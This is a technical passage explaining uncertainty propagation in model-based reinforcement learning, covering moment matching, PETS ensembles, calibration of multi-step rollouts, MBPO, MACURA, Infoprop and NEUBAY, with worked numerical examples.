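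The Gaussian helps here because it misrepresents the two groups. They end near angles of $0$ and $2\pi$, which are both upright, but the Gaussian's mean is $\pi$, where the pendulum hangs straight down. Almost all the new particles therefore have a high cost, which steers the search away from policies that split the trajectories. So the more accurate forecast led to the worse policy. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) also credits moment matching with smoother gradients and fewer local optima than particle methods.

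The refitting has a drawback that Gal and colleagues don't discuss. They keep each dropout pattern fixed so that a function's errors can persist, as they would in reality. But the new particles are drawn from the shared Gaussian, regardless of which function produced which state. If one function always predicts too large a movement, its particle doesn't keep the excess from earlier steps, so most of the benefit of a fixed pattern is lost. The version of moment matching that *HopCast* (2025) uses as a baseline for ensembles has the same problem, since it fits one Gaussian to all the models' predictions together.

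### Keeping several peaks

A mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of several bell curves, can represent the fallen pole exactly with two components. Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026) use such mixtures to forecast the state distribution in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*. At each step, they choose a limited number of representative points, give each point the probability of the region around it, and apply the dynamics to the points. Adding the noise turns the points back into a mixture of Gaussians.

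Unlike moment matching, this method comes with a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the forecast and the true distribution. It also gives a formula for the probability that the state crosses a straight boundary, such as a wall. However, this probability can be wrong even when the Wasserstein distance is small. If the pole is certain to stop a millimetre short of a wall and the forecast is off by two millimetres, the predicted probability of a collision can be 1 when the true probability is 0.

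Prattis and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the noise distribution are known, so their bound doesn't cover errors in a learned model. Mixtures also require a lot of computation in high dimensions, because approximating a distribution of $d$ variables to within a Wasserstein distance of $\epsilon$ generally takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ components. For a system with 12 variables, like the unicycle, halving the error would multiply the number of components by 4,096.

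*GGMPs* (2026) extends Gaussian processes so that a learned model can predict a distribution with several peaks for a given input. Such a model could represent the taxi that either advances a cell or stays put. But if every prediction has two components and we keep them all, we have more than a million components after 20 steps. Sampling avoids this growth because each rollout follows only one branch.

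## PETS: sampling futures from an ensemble of models

PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling", is the method for which Chua and colleagues built their ensemble of networks. It makes no attempt to compute the state distribution by formula. Instead, it sends particles through the networks, as Deep PILCO does, but it fits no Gaussian to them, and the cloud of particles is itself the forecast. It works as follows:

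1. Build five training sets. Each consists of as many random draws from the recorded transitions as there are transitions. The draws can repeat, so each set leaves out about 37 per cent of the transitions.
2. Train one network on each set to predict the mean and variance of the change in every state variable.
3. Propose many sequences of future actions from the current state.
4. For each sequence, start 20 particles from the current state. At every step, one of the networks predicts a Gaussian for a particle's next state, and the particle moves to a random draw from it.
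5. Add up the rewards along each particle's path and average over the 20 particles.
6. Propose new sequences similar to the best ones and repeat steps 4 and 5 a few times.
7. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then return to step 3. After each trial, add the new transitions to the data and return to step 1.

For a single state variable $s'$ with predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, each network minimises the average of

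$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2.$$

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted spread, and the second penalises a large spread. If the average squared error in some region is 0.04, the loss there is lowest at $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, whether the error comes from randomness in the environment or from a poor fit. Far from the training data, the predicted variance sometimes fell to zero or became very large, so Chua and colleagues limited it to the range that the network predicts on that data.

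### Results in 2018

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: the cart-pole, a robot arm reaching for a target, a robot arm pushing an object, and the half-cheetah, a running robot with 17 state variables. At the time, model-based methods learned quickly but usually ended up with worse policies than model-free methods.

PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, in fewer than 100 trials on all four tasks. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less data than PPO and eight times less than SAC, a more efficient model-free algorithm. A Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better on the cart-pole but was too slow to run on the other tasks. The learning curves plot the best reward reached so far, which would hide any later decline in performance.

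Chua and colleagues also compared simpler versions of the model. The full ensemble did best on every task except the cart-pole, and a single network that returns only a point prediction did worst. A single network with a variance output did better than an ensemble of point predictors. These tasks had no added noise, so the variance outputs may have helped by accounting for the networks' own errors.

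The method of carrying uncertainty forward mattered much less than the choice of model, but it made PETS less sensitive to the planning horizon, whereas a deterministic model performed poorly when the horizon was too long. In PETS, the particles spread out until the average reward at distant steps hardly depends on the planned actions, so those steps have little effect on which actions the planner chooses. This protects the plan even if the distant forecast is inaccurate.

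### Keeping or redrawing the network

Step 4 does not specify which network moves each particle. Chua and colleagues tested one version in which each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout, and another in which a network is picked at random at every step. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues note in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that most recent methods choose a new network at random at every step.

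Suppose an object moves by the same unknown amount at every step. Given the data, this drift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and each network predicts one possible drift. A particle that keeps the same drift $d$ moves $100d$ in 100 steps, so the particles' positions have a standard deviation of 1.0. If each particle instead draws a new drift at every step, the draws partly cancel, and the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$.

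*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) describes a third scheme, used in the published code of RWM-U, the robot model that Zymla and colleagues used for comparison. Every ensemble member receives the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so their predictions can't move far apart. In the drift example, they still differ by only 0.01 after 100 steps.

| Scheme | Spread, 1 step | Spread, 10 steps | Spread, 100 steps | True position within one standard deviation, 100 steps |
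|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one network | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 68% |
| Redraw at every step | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Feed back the average | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8% |

The last column averages over all the drifts consistent with the data. The three schemes give the same result for the first step, so a one-step test can't distinguish them.

The difference is smaller in a stable system. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* adds an unknown constant offset to a system that keeps 95 per cent of its state at each step. An offset with standard deviation $\sigma$ produces a long-run spread of $20\sigma$ if it is drawn once and $3.2\sigma$ if it is redrawn at every step.

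Even when a rollout keeps the same network, the error can vary between states. The network may predict too much movement in one state and too little in another. If the rollout keeps reaching new states where the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and redrawing the network gives nearly the same spread. If the rollout returns to a state, the same error recurs, and only keeping the network reproduces this.

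Five networks also represent only five possible environments. If the true drift and the networks' five drifts are independent draws from the same distribution, the true drift lies outside the range of the five a third of the time. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) use a single network with a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. They draw one set of weights for each rollout and keep it throughout, so every rollout can simulate a different possible environment. They did not compare this approach with ensembles.

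### Two targets for a forecast

Frauenknecht and colleagues find that redrawing makes a forecast too wide, overstating the randomness of the environment, whereas *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* finds that it makes the forecast too narrow, understating the uncertainty. Both can be right, because they compare the forecast with different distributions.

To see this, suppose the true drift in the drift example is 0.008 and each step also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. We can then compare three distributions after 100 steps.

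| Distribution after 100 steps | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of a position above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the environment produces | 0.8 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| Justified belief, given the data | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Forecast with redrawn drift | 0 | 0.14 | about one in a trillion |

If we ran this environment many times, 2.3 per cent of the runs would end above 1. But a forecaster who has only the data can't know that the drift is 0.008. Across all the environments consistent with the data, weighted by plausibility, 16 per cent of runs would end above 1. The forecast with redrawn drift matches neither figure. Its spread is 40 per cent larger than the spread of runs in this environment, but about a seventh of the spread across the weighted environments.

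In general, let $\theta$ stand for the unknown dynamics, which here means the drift. The variance of the justified belief about the state $s_h$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_h) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(s_h \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[s_h \mid \theta]\big).$$

The first term, 0.01 in the example, is aleatoric, and the second, 1.0, is epistemic. The environment's distribution has no epistemic part because the real drift is a fixed number, so one forecast distribution can't match both targets until there is enough data to determine the drift.

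Chua and colleagues point out that we can estimate the two terms separately if each particle keeps its network. The variance among particles with the same network is aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' averages is epistemic. Redrawing the network mixes networks within each particle's path, so we can't separate the two terms.

Whether a forecast should include epistemic uncertainty depends on its use. A policy that learns from simulated data should train on transitions like those it will encounter in reality, so Frauenknecht and colleagues remove the epistemic noise from their rollouts. An engineer deciding whether to switch on a robot needs the epistemic uncertainty included, because not knowing the drift is part of the risk. If an explanation gives a 16 per cent chance of a collision, the reader should know whether that figure comes from randomness in the environment or a lack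 of data.

### What more particles can and can't do

As the number of particles $n$ grows, the forecast approaches the model's own distribution. If an event has probability $p$ under the model and the particles are independent, the estimate of $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Halving this standard error therefore takes four times as many particles.

If an event has probability 0.05, an estimate of that probability from 20 particles has a standard error of 0.049, about as large as the probability. The chance that none of the 20 particles shows the event is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the event at least once requires 59 particles, and a standard error of 0.005 requires 1,900.

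Chua and colleagues found 20 particles sufficient in all their experiments, where the planner only had to compare average rewards. But choosing the highest average still favours action sequences whose simulated rewards were high by chance. If 500 sequences are equally good and each average has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest average will be about 3 points too high.

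Adding particles doesn't correct a wrong model. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.10. The root-mean-square error of the estimate is 0.070 with 20 particles and 0.050 with 2,000, and adding more barely reduces the error.

### Calibration many steps ahead

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 20 per cent happen 20 per cent of the time. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that models for planning need to be calibrated, but point out that this isn't enough. For example, the machine that a mechanic repairs with probability 0.3 per step works 75 per cent of the time in the long run. A model that always gives it a 75 per cent chance of working at the next step is calibrated, but useless when the machine is broken and the real chance is 30 per cent. A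 good forecast also has to be sharp, meaning that its probabilities are as close to 0 or 1 as the evidence allows.

Malik and colleagues correct a trained model with a function that maps its predicted probabilities to the frequencies observed on separate data. If outcomes fall below the model's 90th percentile only 80 per cent of the time, the function relabels it as the 80th. They applied this to a version of PETS that draws the next state at every step from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the ensemble's predictions. On the half-cheetah, the corrected version came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, with half the data PETS needed.

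They also tested the correction on stock orders for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. It cut unmet demand by almost half but more than doubled waste. The total of the two fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units.

Neither experiment shows that rollouts are calibrated many steps ahead. For the control tasks, Malik and colleagues illustrate calibration only with one-step predictions on the cart-pole. Their sales model predicts each of the next five days directly from today's data, so it doesn't feed its predictions back in as inputs. They also prove that a calibrated model gives a policy's correct value, but only as an average over the states the policy visits in the long run. The theorem holds for the machine model that always predicts 75 per cent, even though that model makes the same prediction for a broken machine as for a working one.

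A model can be calibrated for one step and still be miscalibrated over a long rollout. In the drift example without noise, the one-step forecast is perfectly calibrated over the possible drifts. But if the drift is redrawn at every step, only 8 per cent of the true positions lie within one standard deviation of the predicted mean after 100 steps.

Singh tested how well the disagreement between ensemble members in RWM-U's published model matches the model's errors, using 20 separate trajectories of the ANYmal D robot. If the errors were Gaussian and the disagreement had the right size, 68 per cent of the true values would lie within one standard deviation of the forecast. The share was 16 per cent at the first step and 4.6 per cent over the first 100 steps. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions instead of the average, the share rose to 33 per cent. RWM-U's policy training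 follows a single member in each simulated environment, but Singh did not test that code.

He also trained his own ensembles and tested them on recordings not used in training. When each member continued from its own predictions, the share over the first 100 steps was 42 per cent for five members that had most of their network in common, as in RWM-U, and 48 per cent for three fully separate networks. Five separate networks reached 60 per cent, but on only four trajectories. The separate networks also had more parameters in total, so independence may not explain the whole improvement.

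These figures cover only the disagreement between members, because the variance that RWM-U's networks output was almost zero. Singh traces this to the loss in the code, which squares the distance between the true next state and a random sample from the predicted Gaussian. On average this gives $(\mu - s')^2 + \sigma^2$, which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$ however random the environment is. In a test with known noise, a network with this loss predicted noise 22 times too small. With a likelihood loss of the kind PETS uses, the average prediction was within 2 per cent of the true level.

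No single factor corrects the disagreement at every horizon. To cover 68 per cent of the true values, the published model's disagreement has to be multiplied by 6.6 at the first step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. This corrected the one-standard-deviation range at every horizon. But over 100 steps, the two-standard-deviation range contained only 84 per cent of the true values instead of 95, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian. On recordings that his own models had not seen, the factors worked in only 72 of 180 cases, though the pooled share over 100 steps was 67 per cent, close to the target of 68.

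Singh's evidence comes from one robot, one gait and a small dataset, and RWM-U differs from PETS in its loss and its shared network. We therefore can't use his results to estimate how miscalibrated other ensembles are, but they are a reason to check each ensemble's calibration at the horizon where it will be used.

Training on rollouts doesn't guarantee calibration either. On recordings from a balancing unicycle robot, Brunzema and colleagues compared one-step training with training on a loss computed from the model's own rollouts. The rollout loss doubled the median one-step squared error, from 0.005 to 0.010, but cut the median error after 100 steps from 0.371 to 0.021. On several simulated systems, however, models trained with the rollout loss produced forecast ranges that contained the true trajectories less often than those of models trained with an older multi-step loss.

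### Why all the members can be wrong

Disagreement between the networks measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose each network's estimate of the drift has a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.03 and an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If each particle keeps the same network throughout, the forecast after 100 steps has a spread of about 1, but its centre is typically off by about 3. Only 26 per cent of the true positions lie within one standard deviation of the forecast's centre, and adding networks hardly improves this.

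The members share errors when none of them can represent the real dynamics. Suppose the true change in a state $x$ is $x^2$, but every member can learn only a straight line. With plenty of data spread evenly between 0 and 1, they all learn the line $x - 1/6$. At $x = 2$ they all predict a change of 1.83, while the true change is 4. More data between 0 and 1 brings the members' predictions closer together but doesn't reduce this error. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore treat disagreement between members as a good sign of model error only if the model has enough capacity to represent the environment.

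A variance output can cover part of an error that the models share, but it wrongly treats that error as randomness in the system. In the example, a constant variance fitted to the same data gives a standard deviation of 0.075, although the system is deterministic. A rollout then adds new noise with this standard deviation at every step, while the real error is the same whenever the state returns to the same value.

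Missing inputs have a similar effect. For example, networks trained only on a drone's orientation angles and motor voltages all learn the same average over different rates of turning, and resampling the data can't supply the missing rate. Members can differ even less when they share most of their network, as in RWM-U, where 89 per cent of each member's parameters are shared.

Disagreement can still show where errors are likely to be larger. For RWM-U's published model, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over the first 100 steps. Disagreement ranked the errors better than the number of steps did, so the correlation was not just due to both growing along a rollout. Such a ranking can help us decide when to stop a rollout, since we can tune the threshold by trial and error, but we can't use it alone to estimate how likely the robot is to fall.

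## MBPO and Infoprop: when to stop a simulated trajectory

A model that is accurate on past data can become inaccurate once an agent uses it to choose a policy. One reason is model exploitation, in which searching for the highest predicted return favours policies whose return the model overestimates.

Suppose an agent compares 100 policies whose true returns have a standard deviation of 1 point. The model's estimate of each return has an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors average about zero over all 100 policies, but for the policy with the highest estimate, the estimate is on average 3.5 points above the mean and the true return is only 1.8 points above it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, these averages become 7.9 and 0.8 points. In both cases, the true return of the best policy is on average 2.5 points above the mean.

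The search can also lead the agent to states that the recorded data don't cover. A test on recorded data contains few of these states, so it overstates the model's accuracy in use. An agent that then acts in the real environment discovers the model's errors in these states and collects data that correct them, which isn't possible when it learns only from a fixed dataset.

In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) tried to make a trained policy for a simulated robot arm, which reaches for a target, more robust to changes in the arm's mechanics. They did this by planning in the learned model before each action. This worked when they cut off rollouts wherever the ensemble's networks disagreed too much. Without the cut-off, the arm did worse than with the original policy.

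### Short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimization, or MBPO, limits exploitation by keeping rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced the method, which repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every transition.
2. An ensemble of seven networks learns from the stored transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, as in PETS.
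3. Starting from randomly chosen stored states, the current policy acts in the model for $k$ steps. A randomly chosen network predicts each step.
4. The model-free algorithm SAC trains the policy on the simulated transitions.

An episode may last 1,000 steps, but the model never has to predict more than $k$ steps in a row, because a rollout can start from any state the agent has reached in the real environment. The learned value function estimates the rewards that come after the rollout.

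Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how much these branched rollouts can overestimate a policy's return. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let $\varepsilon'$ bound the model's one-step error in the states that the new policy visits, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest reward. After we combine two of its terms, the bound is

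$$\eta \;\ge\; \eta_{\text{branch}} - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the true return and $\eta_{\text{branch}}$ the return estimated with branched rollouts. The first term is the price of starting from states that an older policy chose. It shrinks with longer rollouts, since the new policy then determines more of the trajectory. The second term is the model's accumulated error, which grows with each step.

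Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the second by $\varepsilon'/(1-\gamma)$. Another step therefore reduces their sum as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon'$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 69 steps if $\varepsilon' = 0.05$, 11 steps if $\varepsilon' = 0.09$, and zero if $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1 or more.

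We normally know the model's error, $\varepsilon_m$, only for the old policy's states. Without further assumptions, Janner and colleagues could only replace $\varepsilon'$ with $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$. Every simulated step then loosens the bound, so the bound is tightest when the model isn't used at all. They therefore measured how quickly the error grows as the policy changes, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had learned from more data. If the error is about $\varepsilon_m + g\,\varepsilon_\pi$, where $g$ is the measured rate of growth, a first simulated step can improve the bound only if $g$ is below 1.

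Even then, the bound justifies short rollouts only in principle. In the example with 69 steps, the possible overestimate is about 17 times the highest return the agent could earn.

Janner and colleagues tested several rollout lengths on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Rollouts that grew from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet these produced worse policies than shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

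MBPO learned much faster than the model-free methods of its time. On the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Giving SAC as many policy updates per real step, but no simulated data, sped it up only marginally, so most of MBPO's gain came from the model.

Janner and colleagues found little sign that policies exploited the model's errors. On the hopper, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all tasks the model tended to underestimate the return. But when they replayed one 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times, the rollouts drifted apart and the regular hopping motion faded. The model was still good enough to train a policy on short rollouts, even though it could not accurately predict the robot's position several hundred steps ahead.

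### From how long to where

At any point in training, MBPO gives all rollouts the same length, even though a model may be accurate near one state and useless near another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, which uses the ensemble's disagreement to estimate where the model is accurate and continues a rollout only while the disagreement at its current state is below a threshold.

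MACURA compares the predicted distributions of every pair of networks and averages the results. For a single state variable and two networks that predict the same variance $\sigma^2$ but different means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the measure reduces to

$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}.$$

A difference of 0.1 between the means therefore gives a disagreement of 0.5 if the standard deviation of the predicted noise is 0.05, and 0.00125 if it is 1.

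MACURA updates the threshold during training. All rollouts start from recorded states, so it treats the disagreement at the first step as typical of states near the recorded data. In each round, it computes the 95th percentile of these first-step values, averages the percentiles from all rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a factor that the user tunes for each task. It also limits rollouts to ten steps, because small errors still add up near the recorded data.

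Frauenknecht and colleagues used a pendulum with known dynamics to check whether disagreement indicates error. They trained an ensemble on trajectories that form a spiral in the two-dimensional state space, then mapped the disagreement and an upper bound on the model's total variation error. Both were low near the spiral and high away from it.

On the standard simulated robots, MACURA usually learned substantially faster than MBPO, and it often ended with better policies than SAC. Setting the threshold too high led to model exploitation, while setting it too low made training unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the low threshold limited the simulated data to too narrow a range of states, so the value function overfitted.

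### How Infoprop works

MACURA decides where to stop, but it carries uncertainty forward in the ordinary way, with a random network at each step. Infoprop, which Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changes both parts. For one state variable and $E$ networks with predicted means $\mu_e$ and variances $\sigma_e^2$, a step of the rollout works as follows:

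1. Fuse the predictions into a single estimate of what the environment does, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise:

$$\frac{1}{\bar\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

2. Estimate the part of the spread that comes from ignorance, using the distances between the networks' means and the fused mean: $\delta^2 = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$.
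3. Draw a next state $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen network. This sample contains both the environment's noise and the network's own error.
4. Infer which environment state the sample stands for. With $K = \bar\sigma^2/(\bar\sigma^2+\delta^2)$, draw the next state of the rollout from a Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu + K(\hat s-\bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2$.
5. Measure the information lost, which is the entropy of that last Gaussian. It gives roughly the number of bits needed to specify the environment state to a chosen precision.
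6. Stop if the loss at this step is too large, or if the total loss since the start of the rollout is too large. Otherwise continue from the new state.

Step 4 is the update that a Kalman filter uses to estimate a quantity from a noisy measurement. If the networks agree, $K$ is 1 and the rollout keeps the sample. If they disagree strongly, $K$ is close to 0 and the sample has little effect on the rollout.

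Suppose the predicted noise and the disagreement each have a standard deviation of 0.01. An ordinary sample then has a standard deviation of 0.014. Infoprop pulls each sample halfway back to the fused mean and adds a little new noise, which brings the standard deviation down to 0.01. At a precision of 0.001, the step loses 4.9 bits of information. If the disagreement is only 0.002, the loss falls to 3.0 bits.

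Sampling directly from the fused Gaussian would give the same distribution of next states. Steps 3 to 5 are included to measure how much information the rollout still contains about the real environment.

Infoprop sets two limits using the losses it computes from the model's predictions on recorded transitions. It stops a rollout if the loss at one step exceeds the 99th percentile of those losses, or if the rollout's total loss so far exceeds 100 times their 1st percentile. It checks each state variable separately and stops as soon as one exceeds either limit.

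### Infoprop in simulation

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared Infoprop with ordinary ensemble sampling on a one-dimensional random walk, where each step adds a random action and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained five tiny networks, each with two hidden units, and drew 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps with each method. The ensemble sampling rollouts spread much too widely, while the Infoprop rollouts followed the true distribution closely and were only slightly too wide. The walk is an easy test because a simple linear formula describes its average motion, so even small networks can avoid a large shared error.

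Frauenknecht and colleagues compared 20-step rollouts on the hopper without a stopping rule. For the state variable they plotted, Infoprop stayed much closer to the real data than ordinary sampling did. With Infoprop's stopping rules, its rollouts ran for up to 100 steps, while MBPO's ran for 11 and MACURA's for at most 10. When all three methods were allowed up to 100 steps, MBPO's rollouts spread very widely, and MACURA's became inconsistent with the real data later on.

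Policies trained on Infoprop rollouts matched or outperformed MACURA's on the main benchmark tasks and substantially outperformed MBPO's. They also outperformed SAC while using a fraction of the real data. Rollouts were on average much longer than in the earlier methods on all of these tasks except the ant, where they became shorter during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this shortening to the model overfitting to its initial data.

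On the simulated humanoid, Infoprop learned more slowly than MACURA, and its performance became unstable towards the end, even though the simulated data still matched the real data. On the hopper, a stricter limit on the loss per step gave the best data but an unstable policy, while a looser limit gave steadier learning. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, made learning stable even with the strict limit. The instability therefore came from how the agent learned from the data, not from poor rollouts.

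### Eleven minutes on a real robot

The Mini Wheelbot is a small unicycle robot that balances with a reaction wheel. Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe built it as a testbed for learning-based control (*The Mini Wheelbot*, 2025). It is unstable and its turning motion is highly nonlinear, but it can stand up by itself after a fall, which makes repeated experiments easier.

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, used Infoprop to teach the robot to race around a fixed track. A person first drove it for about a minute, using a joystick to send commands to an existing controller. From then on, the robot collected its own data, and a computing cluster retrained the model and the policy between drives. Training used no physics simulator. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after 11.

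| | Joystick and existing controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The learned policy completed more than three times as many laps and took fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way. Subhasish and colleagues point out that slipping is hard to model in a physics simulator.

The result shows that long simulated rollouts can be useful on a fast, unstable machine. But it comes from a single training run, and the existing controller was not designed for racing. Subhasish and colleagues also didn't train the robot with MBPO or MACURA, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to Infoprop's way of propagating and stopping rollouts.

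### Removing the cap on length

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset, with no further contact with the environment. Most methods therefore penalise actions that the data don't cover and keep rollouts short. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, a method that does neither. NEUBAY trains an ensemble of 100 networks, uses the same network throughout each rollout, and stops the rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, by default the largest disagreement found in the dataset. The only other limit on a rollout is the length of an episode.

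In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps, and a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Lower thresholds made the rollouts shorter and the policies much worse. The table shows average scores on two sets of simulated robot tasks from the benchmarks D4RL and NeoRL.

| Threshold, as a percentile of disagreement in the data | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
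|---|---|---|
| 90th | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 99th | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 99.9th | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Maximum | 80.1 | 64.7 |

Ni and colleagues trace the low scores to overestimated values. After $H$ simulated steps, the target for training the value function is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H\,\hat Q,$$

where the $\hat r$ are predicted rewards and $\hat Q$ is the value function's own estimate for the rest of the future. Training a prediction towards a target that contains another learned prediction is known as bootstrapping. If $\hat Q$ is 50 points too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 45 points too high with ten simulated steps, but only 7 points too high with 200. The inflated target then raises the next estimate, and offline there is no real experience to bring it down again.

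This helps explain why Janner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about long rollouts. Their agent kept collecting real data, which could correct inflated values, and their long rollouts continued even where the model was unreliable.

The long rollouts also depended on layer normalization inside the model. On the half-cheetah, it kept predicted states within a limited range, but when Ni and colleagues left it out, the states grew without limit after about ten steps. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered the D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 65.9.

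NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. Over whole benchmarks, it scored below the best cautious method. The gap was small on D4RL locomotion, where the best rival scored 83.6, and larger on NeoRL, where the best rival scored 73.3. On a set of ant maze tasks, NEUBAY scored 28.8 and the best model-based rival scored 64.9. The maze data cover few states, and the ant's frequent contacts make its motion hard to model. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common in such comparisons, but someone who had only the dataset couldn't do it.

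### When disagreement misses the error

All these stopping rules assume that the ensemble disagrees where the model is wrong. The pendulum experiment and the strong rank correlation that Singh found for the ANYmal D robot support this assumption. But if all the networks share an error, as when they fit a straight line to a curved function, they agree with each other and the rules don't stop the rollout.

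Infoprop also assumes that the fused prediction has no systematic error. For the object that drifts by an unknown amount at each step, the true drift was 0.008, but the drifts the networks predicted were centred on zero. After 100 steps, Infoprop's forecast has the right standard deviation, 0.10, but is centred on 0 instead of 0.8. It therefore gives almost no probability to positions above 1, where the real object ends in 2.3 per cent of runs.

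Infoprop's limits might not stop such a rollout. They are set relative to the losses on the recorded transitions, so if the networks disagree equally everywhere, every step looks normal and the rollout can run for 100 steps. The limits detect states that are less familiar than the training data, but not a model that is equally poor everywhere.

The formula for the information lost has another weakness. The variance in step 4 equals $\bar\sigma^2\delta^2/(\bar\sigma^2+\delta^2)$, which can never exceed the predicted noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$. If the networks predict noise of 0.001 but disagree by 1, the step loses only 2.0 bits at a precision of 0.001, less than the 3.0 bits lost when they predict noise of 0.01 and disagree by 0.002. A very large disagreement can therefore go undetected unless the predicted noise rises with it. MACURA's measure instead gives the same disagreement more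 weight when the predicted noise is small.

### What the stopped rollouts leave out

Even with a perfect measure of model error, stopping rollouts when they reach unfamiliar states biases the sample. The remaining rollouts include only futures in which nothing unfamiliar happens.

This bias is often acceptable for training a policy. SAC learns from individual transitions, and whether these rules keep a transition does not depend on the next state the model sampled. Stopping therefore changes how often each state appears in the training data, but not the predicted outcomes of an action in that state. The value function also estimates the rewards after the rollout ends. The bias can still do harm by making the data too narrow, as in MACURA's unstable runs.

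When a rollout used for forecasting stops early, nothing replaces the steps it would have simulated. Suppose an object starts at 0 and moves one unit left or right at each step with equal probability, and the recorded data cover only positions from −3 to 3. The model is perfect within this range, and a rollout stops when it reaches −4 or 4. After 16 steps, 34 per cent of the rollouts are still running.

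| After 16 steps | All futures | Rollouts still running |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of position | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability of being at the start | 20% | 41% |
| Probability of being 4 or more units away | 45% | 0% |

The forecast is too narrow because the stopping rule removes every trajectory that goes far. The model makes no error on any step it predicts, and more rollouts wouldn't help. Similarly, the close match between Infoprop's long hopper rollouts and the real data is weaker evidence than it seems, because the stopping rules had already removed the rollouts that looked unreliable. The 20-step comparison without stopping is a fairer test of how Infoprop propagates uncertainty.

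We can avoid the bias by counting the stopped rollouts as unknown. Let $c$ be the share of rollouts that reach step $h$, and $q$ the share of these in which an event occurs at that step. If the model is accurate until each rollout stops, then apart from sampling error the event's probability $p$ satisfies

$$cq \;\le\; p \;\le\; cq + (1-c).$$

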